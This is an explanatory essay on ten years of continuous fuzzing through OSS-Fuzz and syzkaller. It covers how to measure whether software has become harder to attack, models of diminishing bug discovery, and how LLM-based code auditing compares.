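# Continuous fuzzing after ten years: has it hardened software, and what does its record predict for AI code auditing?

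## How continuous fuzzing works and what would count as hardening

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other detectable errors. Continuous fuzzing automatically repeats this on the current version of a program as its developers change the code. The main reason for doing it is security. Programs in C and C++ manage memory by hand, and a mistake such as writing past the end of a buffer (a block of memory that holds data) can let whoever supplies the input read secrets or take control of the machine. Google has run continuous fuzzing for open-source projects for free since December 2016, through its OSS-Fuzz service. Syzkaller, a fuzzer also developed at Google, has tested the Linux kernel since 2015. More recently, developers have begun using large language models (LLMs) to read code and point out possible bugs.

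Continuous fuzzing and AI code auditing both find many bugs, but that does not by itself mean the software has become harder to attack. The reason depends on how the search works and what the usual numbers measure.

### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer needs an entry point, normally a small piece of code that a developer has to write. This code, called a harness or fuzz target, takes an arbitrary string of bytes and passes it to the code being tested. In LLVM's *libFuzzer* manual, which documents a widely used fuzzer, the harness is a single function that receives the bytes and their length. A project that reads images would write a harness that passes the bytes to its image decoder. A fuzzer never tests code that no harness reaches, however long it runs.

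The fuzzer starts with a pool of sample inputs and then runs in a loop. It picks an input, changes it slightly (by flipping a bit or inserting a byte, for example), runs the harness on the result and records which parts of the code ran. If the program fails, the fuzzer reports the input that caused the failure. If the program survives and the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds that input to the pool. It discards the other inputs. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, and this kind of fuzzing is called "coverage-guided" because the fuzzer keeps inputs that add coverage.

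The libFuzzer manual uses a toy function to show how much coverage guidance helps. The function crashes only if its input begins with "HI!". A tool that guessed three bytes at random would hit them about once in 16.8 million tries. With coverage guidance, an input that begins with "H" gets one comparison further into the function, so the fuzzer keeps it and next needs to find only the "I". In the manual's sample run, the fuzzer saved its last coverage-raising input at attempt 1,696 and crashed the function soon afterward. Dmitry Vyukov, who created syzkaller, wrote in his slides that keeping such inputs "turns exponential problem into linear" (Vyukov (2016), in *Syzkaller Future development*). This works only where the program checks its input in small steps. An almost correct input fails a whole-file checksum just as a random one does, and the libFuzzer manual advises developers to disable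 such checks in the builds they fuzz.

Many memory errors do not crash a program. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read server memory that could hold private keys while the server kept running normally. Developers therefore compile the program with sanitizers, checks that turn silent errors into crashes. AddressSanitizer catches reads and writes outside a buffer and the use of memory the program has already released. Other sanitizers catch undefined arithmetic, the use of uninitialized memory, and races between threads. A fuzzer can also catch wrong answers, but only if somebody has written a check that fails on them. *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, an arithmetic carry error in OpenSSL.

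### One bug in OSS-Fuzz

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, by Ding and Le Goues, reproduces report number 20000 from the OSS-Fuzz tracker. The report concerns binutils, the GNU project's tools for handling compiled programs. Somebody had already written a harness that passes bytes to the disassembler, which translates machine code back into readable instructions. For any such project, according to Google's *Architecture* page, the developer commits build instructions, OSS-Fuzz compiles the project and its harnesses, and ClusterFuzz, Google's distributed fuzzing system, downloads the result and starts fuzzing. By default OSS-Fuzz does this at least once a day for every project, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, by Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025).

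On January 10, 2020, the fuzzer produced an input that made the disassembler compute a number too large for its variable, and a sanitizer stopped the program. For each new failure, ClusterFuzz compares the crash with known bugs, shortens the input, and tests older versions of the code to find when the failure began. It found that this one began between December 17 and 19, and filed a report that only the project's members could see. Within 27 hours of filing, ClusterFuzz had confirmed a fix and closed the report. It became public on February 10.

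Fix latency, the time from report to fix, is often confused with a bug's lifespan, the time from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. In this case, fix latency was about a day and the lifespan was between 23 and 25 days.

The report stayed private so that maintainers could fix the bug before attackers learned of it, and a disclosure deadline discourages them from delaying the fix. At the time, OSS-Fuzz published a report 30 days after the fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever came first. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* now call for publication after 90 days or when a fix is released, whichever is earlier, with up to 14 days' grace if maintainers have already scheduled a patch.

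The pipeline can move faster than it did for binutils. In a case described in Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016), the fuzzer found a buffer overflow in FreeType, a font library on more than a billion devices, a few hours after the faulty change. The maintainer fixed it and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix, all within a day. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has also attached a proposed patch to some reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. An AI agent called CodeMender writes the patch, and for now Google engineers review it before the maintainers see it (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026).

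### From line noise to OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing goes back to a rainstorm in the 1980s, when a researcher was logged in from home over a phone line and the rain put stray characters into his commands. Those characters crashed ordinary programs, so he and two colleagues deliberately fed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reports that 24% to 33% of the utilities they tried crashed or hung, depending on the version of UNIX. They counted only crashes and hangs as faults, and called this a coarse notion of correctness.

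Continuous fuzzing began with Google's Chrome browser. Arya (2022), a founding member of Chrome's security team, dates the first prototype at Google to 2009–2010 and the full pipeline, ClusterFuzz, to 2011–2012. Chromium's *Fuzzing for Security* (2012) reports that by April 2012 ClusterFuzz ran about fifty million test cases a day on some six thousand copies of the browser. In the same decade, coverage-guided tools such as AFL and libFuzzer replaced purely random ones. Syzkaller, whose public repository dates from October 12, 2015 (Ecosyste.ms), applies coverage guidance to the kernel, where the inputs are sequences of system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system) instead of files. A companion service, syzbot, runs it continuously and reports what it finds. OSS-Fuzz, which runs on ClusterFuzz, opened to outside projects in December 2016. Google's stated rationale, in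 *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz* (2019), was that fuzzing must be continuous, large in scale and part of normal development to be truly effective.

### How LLM auditing differs

An LLM auditor starts from the source code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a system in which software directs the model to one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and prompts it to write a test case that triggers the bug. The model forms a hypothesis, writes a test, runs it, and drops the hypothesis if nothing fails. (Mozilla's engineers call the software around the model a "harness", a term also used for fuzz targets, but the two are unrelated.) For memory errors, the check is often the same as in fuzzing, because Mozilla built the system on its fuzzing infrastructure and relies on AddressSanitizer to report the failure.

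AI auditing tools do not need anyone to write an entry point in advance, and some do not need a program that compiles. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a network-transfer tool of about 180,000 lines of C. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), he points out that curl can be built for more combinations of operating systems and optional libraries than older analyzers could cover. The AI tools read all of the code whatever the build, and he thinks this is a main reason they found so much.

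A model can also find errors that don't cause crashes. One tool reported that curl's code for TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, accepted packets from any address in the middle of a transfer, so a stranger on the network could insert their own content. The program runs normally while this happens, so a standard sanitizer doesn't detect it. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes the core limitation of fuzzing as "adaptivity without semantic grounding", meaning that a fuzzer responds to what the program does without any information about what the code is for. The same limitation can hide memory errors. In Firefox, a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit field, and fuzzers missed the bug for years. This is probably because roughly the same code runs for a table of a thousand rows as for one of sixty thousand, so coverage gives a fuzzer little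 sign that it is getting closer to the overflow.

A fuzzer's report proves the bug by including an input that makes the program fail. Kilian and Ingram put fuzzing's false-positive rate near zero and say that purely LLM-based scanners often have a high one. They add that scanning large codebases continuously with the best models costs more than most projects can afford. Mozilla's early trials with older LLMs failed because of false positives, and requiring a working test case made the method practical. That requirement is harder to meet for a flaw like the TFTP one, where someone has to judge what the code should do.

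### Yardsticks for hardening

Hardening here means a lasting fall in the number of exploitable bugs that remain in the code, or in the number that reach users. Nobody can count undiscovered bugs, so every available measure is indirect, and most can change for reasons unrelated to security.

The number of bugs found is the easiest measure to obtain and the easiest to misread. Suppose a project contains 1,000 latent bugs (bugs present but not yet found), and in one year fuzzing finds 300 of them and the maintainers fix them all. If that year's code changes add 100 new bugs, the number of latent bugs falls to 800. If they add 300, it stays at 1,000, and if they add 500, it grows to 1,200. The number of bugs found is 300 in all three cases. It shows that 300 real defects existed and, if the fixes held, no longer do, but it doesn't show whether the project has fewer latent bugs than before.

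Fuzzing found many bugs in the Linux kernel, but there was little sign of hardening. In *syzbot*, a talk at a Linux conference, Vyukov (2018) estimated that every stable release contained more than 20,000 bugs, many of them not yet found, and said this was not getting better. A year later, in *syzbot update and open problems*, Vyukov (2019) counted 2,281 reported bugs, of which developers had fixed 1,523. Syzbot was finding about three bugs a day, and developers were fixing two.

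A falling count is also hard to interpret. There may be few findable bugs left, but a harness that reaches little code also stops finding bugs. In *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026), Shirai, Nourry and colleagues excluded projects with fewer than ten reports. Some of these had only recently joined, but they reasoned that in a project fuzzed for a long time, a near absence of bugs more likely points to a bad setup than to clean code. Comparing the counts of two tools can also mislead. Stenberg notes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the AI tools he ran first had more and easier bugs to find than the later ones.

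The best remedy is to repeat the same test. Miller did so in 1995 with Koski and other new colleagues. In *Fuzz Revisited*, they found that every system they could compare had become noticeably more reliable since the 1990 study, though failure rates were still significant. This shows only that fewer programs fail on random characters. It does not measure bugs that random characters never trigger, or establish that the earlier study caused the improvement.

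Bug counts also include both harmless and dangerous bugs. Of the 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs that Ding and Le Goues studied, 52% mainly made a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Only 2% were writes past the end of a buffer, which can let an attacker run code.

Fix latency measures how long a known bug stays open, and therefore whether maintainers are keeping up. It leaves out the time before discovery, which can be far longer. Shirai and colleagues cite work by Keller and colleagues in which the median OSS-Fuzz bug existed for 324 days but was fixed two days after detection. A median over fixed bugs also leaves out unfixed ones. Ding and Le Goues found that 22% of their bugs were still unfixed, and half of those had been open for more than 437 days. A quick fix may also be incomplete. ClusterFuzz checks that the saved input no longer causes a failure, but a patch can pass that check while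 a similar input still causes one, so the bug needs another fix.

Regressions are bugs that a later change introduces into code that previously worked. Catching them early is the strongest argument for fuzzing continuously instead of once. Zhu and colleagues traced about 77% of some 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs to recent changes, and the share was higher in projects with a long history of fuzzing. That pattern could mean that these projects have run out of old bugs that fuzzing can find, which would be good news. It is equally consistent with developers adding new bugs as fast as ever, because the share of regressions can rise even if the rate of new bugs stays flat or climbs.

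The age of bugs when they are fixed helps show how many old bugs remain. If a search that covers all of the code finds only young bugs, then few old bugs of the kind it can detect are left, but a new method can suddenly reveal others. Mozilla's auditors found a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one in a browser that both Mozilla's staff and outsiders had fuzzed heavily. When finds like these raise the average age of fixed bugs, people are removing old bugs that earlier searches missed and learning that there were more of them than those searches implied. The code has not become worse. Bugs that nobody has found have no known age, so even a low average can hide many old ones.

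The number of bugs that reach users is the closest measure of hardening. The Chrome team reported an early figure of this kind in 2012. ClusterFuzz had found 95 vulnerabilities since the end of 2011, and the team had fixed 44 of them before they got into a stable release. A total of bugs found would not show that those 44 never reached stable-release users. The figure doesn't account for vulnerabilities that ClusterFuzz missed and that shipped.

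For released software, researchers usually count CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, but the count depends on how hard people look and how each project files them. Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs under three CVEs when it released Firefox 150. Another project might have filed hundreds, or none. A severe bug also doesn't necessarily give an attacker a working attack. Mozilla rates bugs by their symptoms, without trying to build an exploit, and in most cases an attacker would need to chain several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of defense.

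## Models and experiments on diminishing returns

Researchers try to infer how many undiscovered bugs a program has from how fast people find new ones. Some conclude that each fix brings a program closer to running out of bugs. Others think the supply is so large that one fix makes no difference. The dispute is older than continuous fuzzing and began with the broader question of whether hunting for vulnerabilities does users any good.

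### Rescorla's case against finding holes

Eric Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compares two ways a vulnerability can become public. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it and the vendor publishes a fix. Attackers learn of the vulnerability from the announcement and break into machines that have not yet been patched, causing a cost Rescorla calls C_pub. In the second, an attacker finds the vulnerability first and exploits it secretly for a while, causing an extra cost, C_priv. The public then learns of it, and the same wave of break-ins follows.

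A researcher who discloses a hole therefore causes C_pub for certain. One who keeps quiet causes no harm unless an attacker independently finds the same hole, which happens with some probability p. Disclosure lowers the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks cost as much as public ones, p has to exceed one half. The value of p depends on how many holes there are. Two people searching a program with ten holes will often find the same one, but in a program with a million they almost never will.

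Rescorla looked for signs that the pool of undiscovered vulnerabilities was shrinking. He used ICAT, a US government index of known vulnerabilities, to count those found each quarter in four operating system releases. The totals included 111 for Windows NT 4.0 and 106 for Solaris 2.5.1. None of the releases showed a statistically significant decline. He then sorted 1,391 vulnerabilities by the year in which they first shipped. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group clearly declined. When he combined all the data and accepted biases that exaggerate depletion, he got a best-case half-life of about 2.5 years, but he could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

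The biggest weakness, which he pointed out himself, is that he had no measure of search effort. A steady number of finds could also come from more and more people searching a shrinking pool. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, noted that the index also lacks many early holes and often records the wrong age for a hole, because people who report one often test only recent versions. Ozment instead traced each hole through the source history of the OpenBSD operating system, and did find a declining rate.

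He also looked for rediscovery. Between 2002 and 2004 Microsoft credited outside reporters with 182 vulnerabilities, and at least two people had independently reported 14 of them (7.7%) before the patch came out. Microsoft usually took less than three months to release a patch, so this is a lot of overlap for such a short period. When Rescorla defended his paper on a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon had already objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

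*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a later, lower estimate of about 5.7% a year for the rediscovery of zero-days (holes the vendor does not know about) that somebody is keeping private. Under Rescorla's inequality, secret attacks would then have to cost over 16 times as much as public ones to justify disclosure, counting only one year. If the rate held for ten years, the probability of rediscovery, p, would reach 44%, and secret attacks would need to cost only 1.25 times as much. The result depends heavily on how long the hole would otherwise have stayed in use.

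Rescorla also replied that even if attackers eventually find every hole, people prefer harm later to harm now. He calculated that at a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker is at least 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher. He doubted that it was, partly because heavy use of a secret hole tends to give it away, and he cited a claim that this takes about a month. Lbath and colleagues cite a later finding that undercuts this claim, with zero-day attacks lasting 312 days on average before anyone discloses the hole.

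Both rediscovery figures also date from when expert hours limited the search. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that automated discovery has removed this limit. Ozment had already named similar tools as an obvious source of rediscovery. If thousands of people point the same AI model at the same code, p should rise, strengthening the case for finding and fixing holes first.

Rescorla's argument applies to software that people are already running. A bug that a fuzzer reports the day after a developer adds it has usually not reached any users, so fixing it exposes nobody. Rescorla himself noted that fixing holes without disclosing them changes the calculation, and that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. His argument still applies to old bugs in released code, because a public fix also shows attackers where to look.

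### Dense and sparse populations

Security researcher Dan Geer argued that each fix meaningfully reduces exposure if vulnerabilities are sparse, but that one more fix is "essentially irrelevant to security" if they are dense (quoted in Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, *Vulnerability Abundance*, 2026). Geer had earlier written with Bruce Schneier and others about the danger of a world that runs on one vendor's operating system, since every machine then has the same vulnerabilities. How much each patch reduces that danger depends on how dense the vulnerabilities are.

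Two recent papers argue on theoretical grounds that vulnerabilities are dense. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), by Jonathan Spring, draws on the result from computability theory that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. According to Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, Spring concludes that there is no reason to doubt that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited. The computability result is solid, but it is weak evidence about any given program, which could have three bugs, or none, even though no method can certify every program.

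Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos go further by building a program that can gain vulnerabilities without limit. Their Vulnerability Factory is a 622-line C program with 11 deliberate flaws. Each run writes and compiles a new module with five more, changing details such as the buffer size so that each needs its own exploit. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities. They also check that each flaw would qualify for its own CVE under the catalogue's rules, which treat flaws in separate components as separate entries.

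The proof works, but the number is infinite only because the program keeps writing new code. The count is finite at any given moment, and a maintainer who corrected the five templates would stop new flaws from appearing. The two researchers expect a similar objection, that all the buffer overflows share one cause, and answer that flaws are catalogued by component. That determines how many entries the flaws would get, but it does not show that a defender has endless work or that ordinary code of fixed length holds endless bugs. They also note that fewer than 6% of published CVEs are ever exploited, so infinitely many vulnerabilities would not mean infinitely many attacks.

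For security, the total number of bugs in a program matters much less than how quickly a search finds the ones that are left. Even a program with infinitely many bugs could yield few to anyone searching it. If a month of searching has a 50% chance of finding the easiest bug, a 25% chance of finding the next, then 12.5%, and so on, an attacker should expect to find one bug in a month. Once developers fix the ten easiest, infinitely many remain, but the attacker should expect to find only about one in a thousand months.

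### The stock equation

A simple model puts that speed next to the rate at which developers add bugs. Let S be the stock of latent bugs, b the number that code changes add each year, and r the fraction of the stock that people find and fix each year. Then

dS/dt = b − rS

The stock of bugs, S, grows when developers add bugs faster than people remove them, and shrinks when removal is faster. It settles where the two rates are equal, at S = b/r, where b is the number of bugs added per year and r is the fraction of the stock removed per year. A bug then survives for 1/r years on average.

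If a project gains 40 bugs a year and a tool finds a fifth of the stock of undiscovered bugs each year (r = 0.2), the stock settles at 200 and the average bug is 5 years old when found. If a tool finds half the stock each year (r = 0.5), the stock settles at 80 and the average age is 2 years. Both tools eventually find 40 bugs a year, because in the long run nobody can find more bugs than developers add. A steady yield therefore doesn't show how hard the software is to attack, but the age of the bugs does. Multiplying the yearly finds by the average age gives the stock (40 × 5 = 200 and 40 × 2 = 80).

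If the project replaces the weaker tool with the stronger one, it finds 87 bugs in the first year, up from 40. By the fifth year the count is down to 46 and falling back toward 40. On a chart this looks like a temporary burst that changed nothing, although the stock of bugs has fallen by more than half. But if inflow rises to 100 bugs a year, say because developers write far more code, the stock goes back to 200 even with the better tool.

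The model assumes that the tool can eventually find every bug, but a fuzzer can't find bugs in code that no harness reaches. Suppose 10 of the 40 new bugs each year are in such code. The other 30 settle into a stock of 60 with an average age of 2 years. After ten years, the unreached code contains another 100 bugs with an average age of 5 years, and that number keeps growing by 10 a year. The project's tracker shows only the reachable bugs until a different tool starts reporting the others.

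### Estimating the total from two hunts

Ecologists estimate the fish in a stretch of river by netting it twice and keeping the first catch out of the water. The same trick, removal-capture, works on bugs in principle. Suppose a hunt finds a fraction p of all N bugs, so the first catch is n1 = pN. After the fixes, N − n1 bugs remain, and an identical hunt finds n2 = p(N − n1). Solving for N gives

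N = n1² / (n1 − n2)

If the first hunt finds 100 bugs and the second finds 80, the formula gives 500 bugs in total, with 320 still there. If the second finds 98, it gives 5,000 in total. The smaller the drop between hunts, the smaller the share of the bugs the first hunt removed.

The formula holds only if both hunts use the same skill and effort, developers add no bugs in between, and every fix works. Ozment lists similar requirements for statistical models of bug discovery in general: the code must change little apart from repairs, and the measure of time must reflect how many people were looking. Calendar dates in a bug tracker meet neither requirement.

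Chance also affects the estimate, because with catches of around 100, it shifts the difference between the two hunts by about 13 either way. A drop of 20 could easily have been a drop of 5, which would imply 2,000 bugs instead of 500. If the second hunt happens to find more than the first, the formula gives no meaningful estimate.

The most damaging assumption is that all bugs are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 400 easy bugs, of which each hunt finds a fifth, and 2,000 hard ones, of which each hunt finds 1%. The first hunt finds 80 easy and 20 hard bugs, and the second finds another 64 easy and 20 hard. The formula gives about 620 bugs, but the true total is 2,400. The estimate is too low because new finds drop as the easy bugs run out, even though nearly all the hard ones remain.

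### Why discoveries fall as 1/t

Some bugs take vastly longer to find than others. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, model this by spreading detection rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many bugs take about a day to find as take about ten days, or a hundred. In the stock equation's notation, each bug now has its own r, and the number of bugs with rates between r and r + dr is (c/r)dr, where c is a constant.

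A bug with rate r is still there after time t with probability e^(−rt), and the search then finds it at rate r. Adding up over all the bugs gives the discoveries per year:

∫ r · e^(−rt) · (c/r) dr = c ∫ e^(−rt) dr ≈ c/t

The r in front cancels the r in the denominator, and the rest integrates to 1/t as long as some bugs typically take much less time than t to find and others take much more. The total found grows as c times the logarithm of t. With c = 100, the search finds bugs at a rate of 100 a year at the end of its first year and 10 a year at the end of its tenth. It finds 69 bugs between years one and two, another 69 between years two and four, and 69 more between years four and eight.

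If all bugs were equally hard to find, discoveries would fall exponentially and soon stop. A 1/t curve falls steeply at first and then hardly at all, so its early part looks like depletion and its late part like an endless supply. The curve also doesn't show how many bugs exist. If this example included every bug with a discovery rate between once in a thousand years and once in a million years, the program would have about 690 more bugs, and ten years of searching would find roughly one of them.

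A better tool moves the project back up the curve. Suppose that after ten years, when the old tool finds only 10 bugs a year, a new one finds every bug ten times as fast. Discoveries jump to 100 a year, fall to 50 after one year, and return to 10 after nine. Over those nine years the project finds 230 bugs, compared with 64 if it had kept the old tool. If the new tool also finds kinds of bugs that the old one could never find, the curve for those bugs starts from the beginning, because the earlier search removed none of them. AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability discovery and so benefits if many bugs remain, describes the history of security tools this way in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*. It says that each advance exposes a new tail of harder bugs, and that the total is finite but nowhere near exhausted.

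The smooth curve of diminishing returns doesn't hold when new bugs keep arriving. Some of each year's new bugs are very hard to find, and these accumulate almost as if fuzzing could not find them at all.

### What longer and larger fuzzing runs find

Böhme and Falk tested how discovery grows with computing power, using data from more than four years of processor time. They did four six-hour runs of libFuzzer on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and twenty runs on each of 25 programs with a known vulnerability. They also ran another fuzzer, AFL, for four days on six large open-source programs. Each time the number of inputs doubled, the fuzzers found roughly the same number of additional bugs or covered branches. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained more than 97% of the variation in most cases. For three of the six large programs, discovery grew even more slowly.

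They call this an exponential cost because a project has to keep doubling its machines to find bugs at a steady pace. In their illustration, Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs on 100 times as many. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 100 times as many machines again to find five more.

Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 times as many machines would cut the time to find the same set of vulnerabilities from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. They divided the times in their recorded runs by 512, so the result is close to a matter of arithmetic, and it assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly. When they ran 32 real fuzzers in parallel that did not share discoveries, these did little better than 32 fuzzers with no coverage guidance. Even so, an attacker needs far less effort to reproduce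 a known, unfixed bug than to find a new one.

The experiment leaves out most of what distinguishes continuous fuzzing, because it started without saved inputs and tested fixed versions of the code. The OSS-Fuzz projects came with inputs saved from earlier fuzzing, but fuzzers that loaded them often stopped making progress almost immediately. Böhme and Falk deleted these inputs so that the fuzzers would have something left to discover. They therefore measured the early part of the curve, while the projects themselves were already far along it.

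The exception was libxml2, a library for reading XML files. Its coverage growth suddenly sped up partway through, and a 90-day run showed two separate straight-line phases. Progress that seems to be tapering off can turn out to be a pause before the fuzzer reaches a new part of the code. Other researchers who commented on the results took a similar view of tools in general. Cornelius Aschermann pointed out that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, and that a fuzzer that knows the input format can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. The exponential growth in effort applies to a given fuzzer and hardly limits what a better one will find.

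Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, looked for the point where coverage stops growing by running 11 fuzzers on 32 widely used programs for a week each, using more than a century of processor time in total. Coverage levelled off for only one program, jsoncpp. For most of the others, it was still growing linearly with the logarithm of time when the week ended. At that rate, each tenfold increase in running time adds the same amount of coverage, so the next such gain would have taken about ten weeks. Statistical methods for predicting the maximum coverage did poorly, as the fuzzers went on to exceed the predicted limits.

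The same researchers also checked 138 projects on OSS-Fuzz and found that coverage had not risen over five months in 72% of them. Logarithmic growth predicts something close to this, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the laboratory result. For a project already fuzzed for three years, five more months is only about an eighteenth of a tenfold increase in time on a logarithmic scale, and the expected gain is tiny. The harnesses may also have reached all the code they can, in which case new harnesses would help but more time would not. We cannot tell from the coverage figures alone which explanation is right.

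### Residual risk

If a fuzzer can always find a little more, a project needs a way to judge what is left. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, discuss stopping when new coverage falls below a threshold, such as ten new branches per 15 minutes. Böhme had proposed a more general approach in *STADS* (2018), which compares fuzzing to an ecological survey. Each branch or bug is a species, each input is a sample, and ecologists have methods for estimating how much a survey has missed.

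The simplest model is the Good–Turing estimator, which uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance of seeing something new. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and exactly five branches have come up only once, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is about five in a million. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the estimator to a campaign that has found no vulnerabilities. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, argue that the chance of reaching new coverage is a good upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a bug.

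The estimates can be too low or too high. Böhme and colleagues found that standard estimators understate the risk for coverage-guided fuzzers, because the estimators assume fixed odds, while these fuzzers change the odds every time they save an input. One rare input that enters a new function may also cover fifty branches, and counting each branch as a separate rarity inflates the estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, April 2026) presents a method that accounts for this dependence.

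Even at a residual risk of one in a billion per input, a machine running 1,000 inputs a second would on average find a bug within 12 days, and a thousand such machines within 17 minutes. The figure also holds only for one fuzzer with one set of harnesses and starting inputs, so an attacker with a different tool faces different odds. With a bug like the Firefox table overflow, a fuzzer could stop finding new branches long before it had any real chance of triggering the bug.

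### Short runs after every change

Continuous fuzzing mostly runs in short sessions. Shirai and colleagues cite an industry guideline that calls for at least a week of fuzzing, and ideally 30 days. They also summarize a study by Klooster and colleagues, which found that 15-minute sessions can detect critical bugs. The logarithmic curve makes this less surprising. If discoveries grow with the logarithm of time, counting from the first second, a 15-minute run finds nearly half of what a 30-day run finds, in 1/2,880 of the computing time. A session that starts from saved inputs also returns almost immediately to code that earlier sessions reached, so it can spend its time testing the effects of the latest change to that code.

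Short fuzzing sessions suit regressions that are easy to trigger, which a project can catch before a release exposes users to them. They are much less likely to find a new bug that would take a month of fuzzing to trigger. Repeated sessions add up to a long search only while the code around the bug stays the same and the fuzzer keeps the inputs that lead toward it.

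## Bugs found over time in OSS-Fuzz projects

By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Chang and colleagues. Google has not given a newer exact figure. Kilian and Ingram wrote only of "tens of thousands of bugs" when they announced automated patches in July 2026. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 count of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs.

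A cumulative total of bugs can only go up, and it doesn't show when the bugs were found or in which projects. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) reports over 550 enrolled projects in April 2022, and Kato and colleagues report 1,320 by August 2025. New projects bring bugs that nobody has fuzzed for, so the total could climb quickly even if the projects already enrolled were yielding fewer bugs each year. To measure whether yields fall, researchers have to follow projects from the day they join.

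### From the first session to the two-thousandth

In a 2025 study, Shirai and colleagues measured how far into a project's fuzzing history each bug was found. They collected 72,660 reports on 1,201 projects from the OSS-Fuzz tracker and kept the 56,173 marked "Fixed". The reports are dated but don't show how many times OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed the project, so the researchers also gathered 3.95 million OSS-Fuzz build logs from March 2017 to January 2025. They matched each report to the project's last successful build before the report appeared. Numbering each project's builds in order then gives the session in which the bug was found. About 98% of projects have one session a day, so for them session 365 comes about a year after joining OSS-Fuzz.

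They studied only projects with at least 365 coverage measurements, which left 878 projects, about 1.12 million sessions and 49,470 reports. The matching worked for 87.3% of those reports and failed for the others because of build failures and similar gaps. For each session number *i*, they then calculated a detection rate:

R_i = P_i / F_i

F_i is the number of projects that reached an *i*-th session, and P_i is the number in which the fuzzer found a bug during that session. The analysis stops at session 2,263, a little over six years in, so that every calculation includes at least 100 projects.

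In the first session, the fuzzer found a bug in almost 36% of projects. In the second, it found one in 20%. The rate first dropped below 5% at the 26th session, when it was 4.90%. From then on it hardly moved, with a median of 2.19% and a slight downward drift. (The study's conclusion gives the later rate as around 5%, and the group's 2026 paper repeats this, but 2.19% is the figure in the results.)

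At a rate of 2.19%, daily sessions find something about every 46 days, or eight times a year and 48 times in six years. The rates for the first 25 sessions add up to at least 1.7 sessions with a find, so most of the days on which fuzzing finds something come long after the early burst. Counting sessions rather than bugs understates the burst, because a session that finds ten bugs counts the same as a session that finds one.

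The steady tail is hard to reconcile with the 1/t curve, which describes one fuzzer searching code that never changes. Starting from 36%, the curve predicts 18% for the second session, close to the real rate. But it predicts 1.4% for the 26th session and 0.1% after a year. The real rate was several times higher at session 26 and about twenty times higher after a year, so something kept adding to the bugs that the fuzzer could find.

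### New bugs or old ones

The bugs may come from new code, where developers keep making mistakes and the fuzzer catches some of them soon afterward. The stock equation predicts a flat rate in this case. Alternatively, the bugs may have been there all along, with the fuzzer reaching them slowly. A flat rate then requires a pool of hard bugs so large that six years of finds barely reduce it. The difference matters for security because catching new bugs stops mistakes that might otherwise have shipped, while finding old ones means that users have been running vulnerable code for years and that an attacker with a better tool could find many more.

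Both explanations produce the same curve, so the curve alone cannot be used to tell them apart. To separate them, researchers need to date when each bug was introduced and plot bugs from before the project joined OSS-Fuzz separately from later ones. Shirai and colleagues did not split their rate this way, but others have dated bugs.

In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme (2021) write that a new project typically produces two or three bug reports a day at first, and then a constant three or four a week. They found that 77% of reported bugs were regressions, and that the chance of a bug being a regression rose from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred. They concluded that only an increasing share of regressions could explain the constant rate.

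That is good evidence that new code is the main source of bugs, with two reservations. First, they counted a bug as a regression if they could identify the change that introduced it. ClusterFuzz does this by testing older builds, and a project that has just joined has few of them. Some of the rise from 20% could therefore come from the growing archive of builds. Second, few projects have several hundred reports. The 23,907 reports that Ding and Le Goues collected from 316 projects average 76 per project, which a project producing three or four a week would pass in about five months. The constant rate and the 92% probably describe a minority of projects with many reports.

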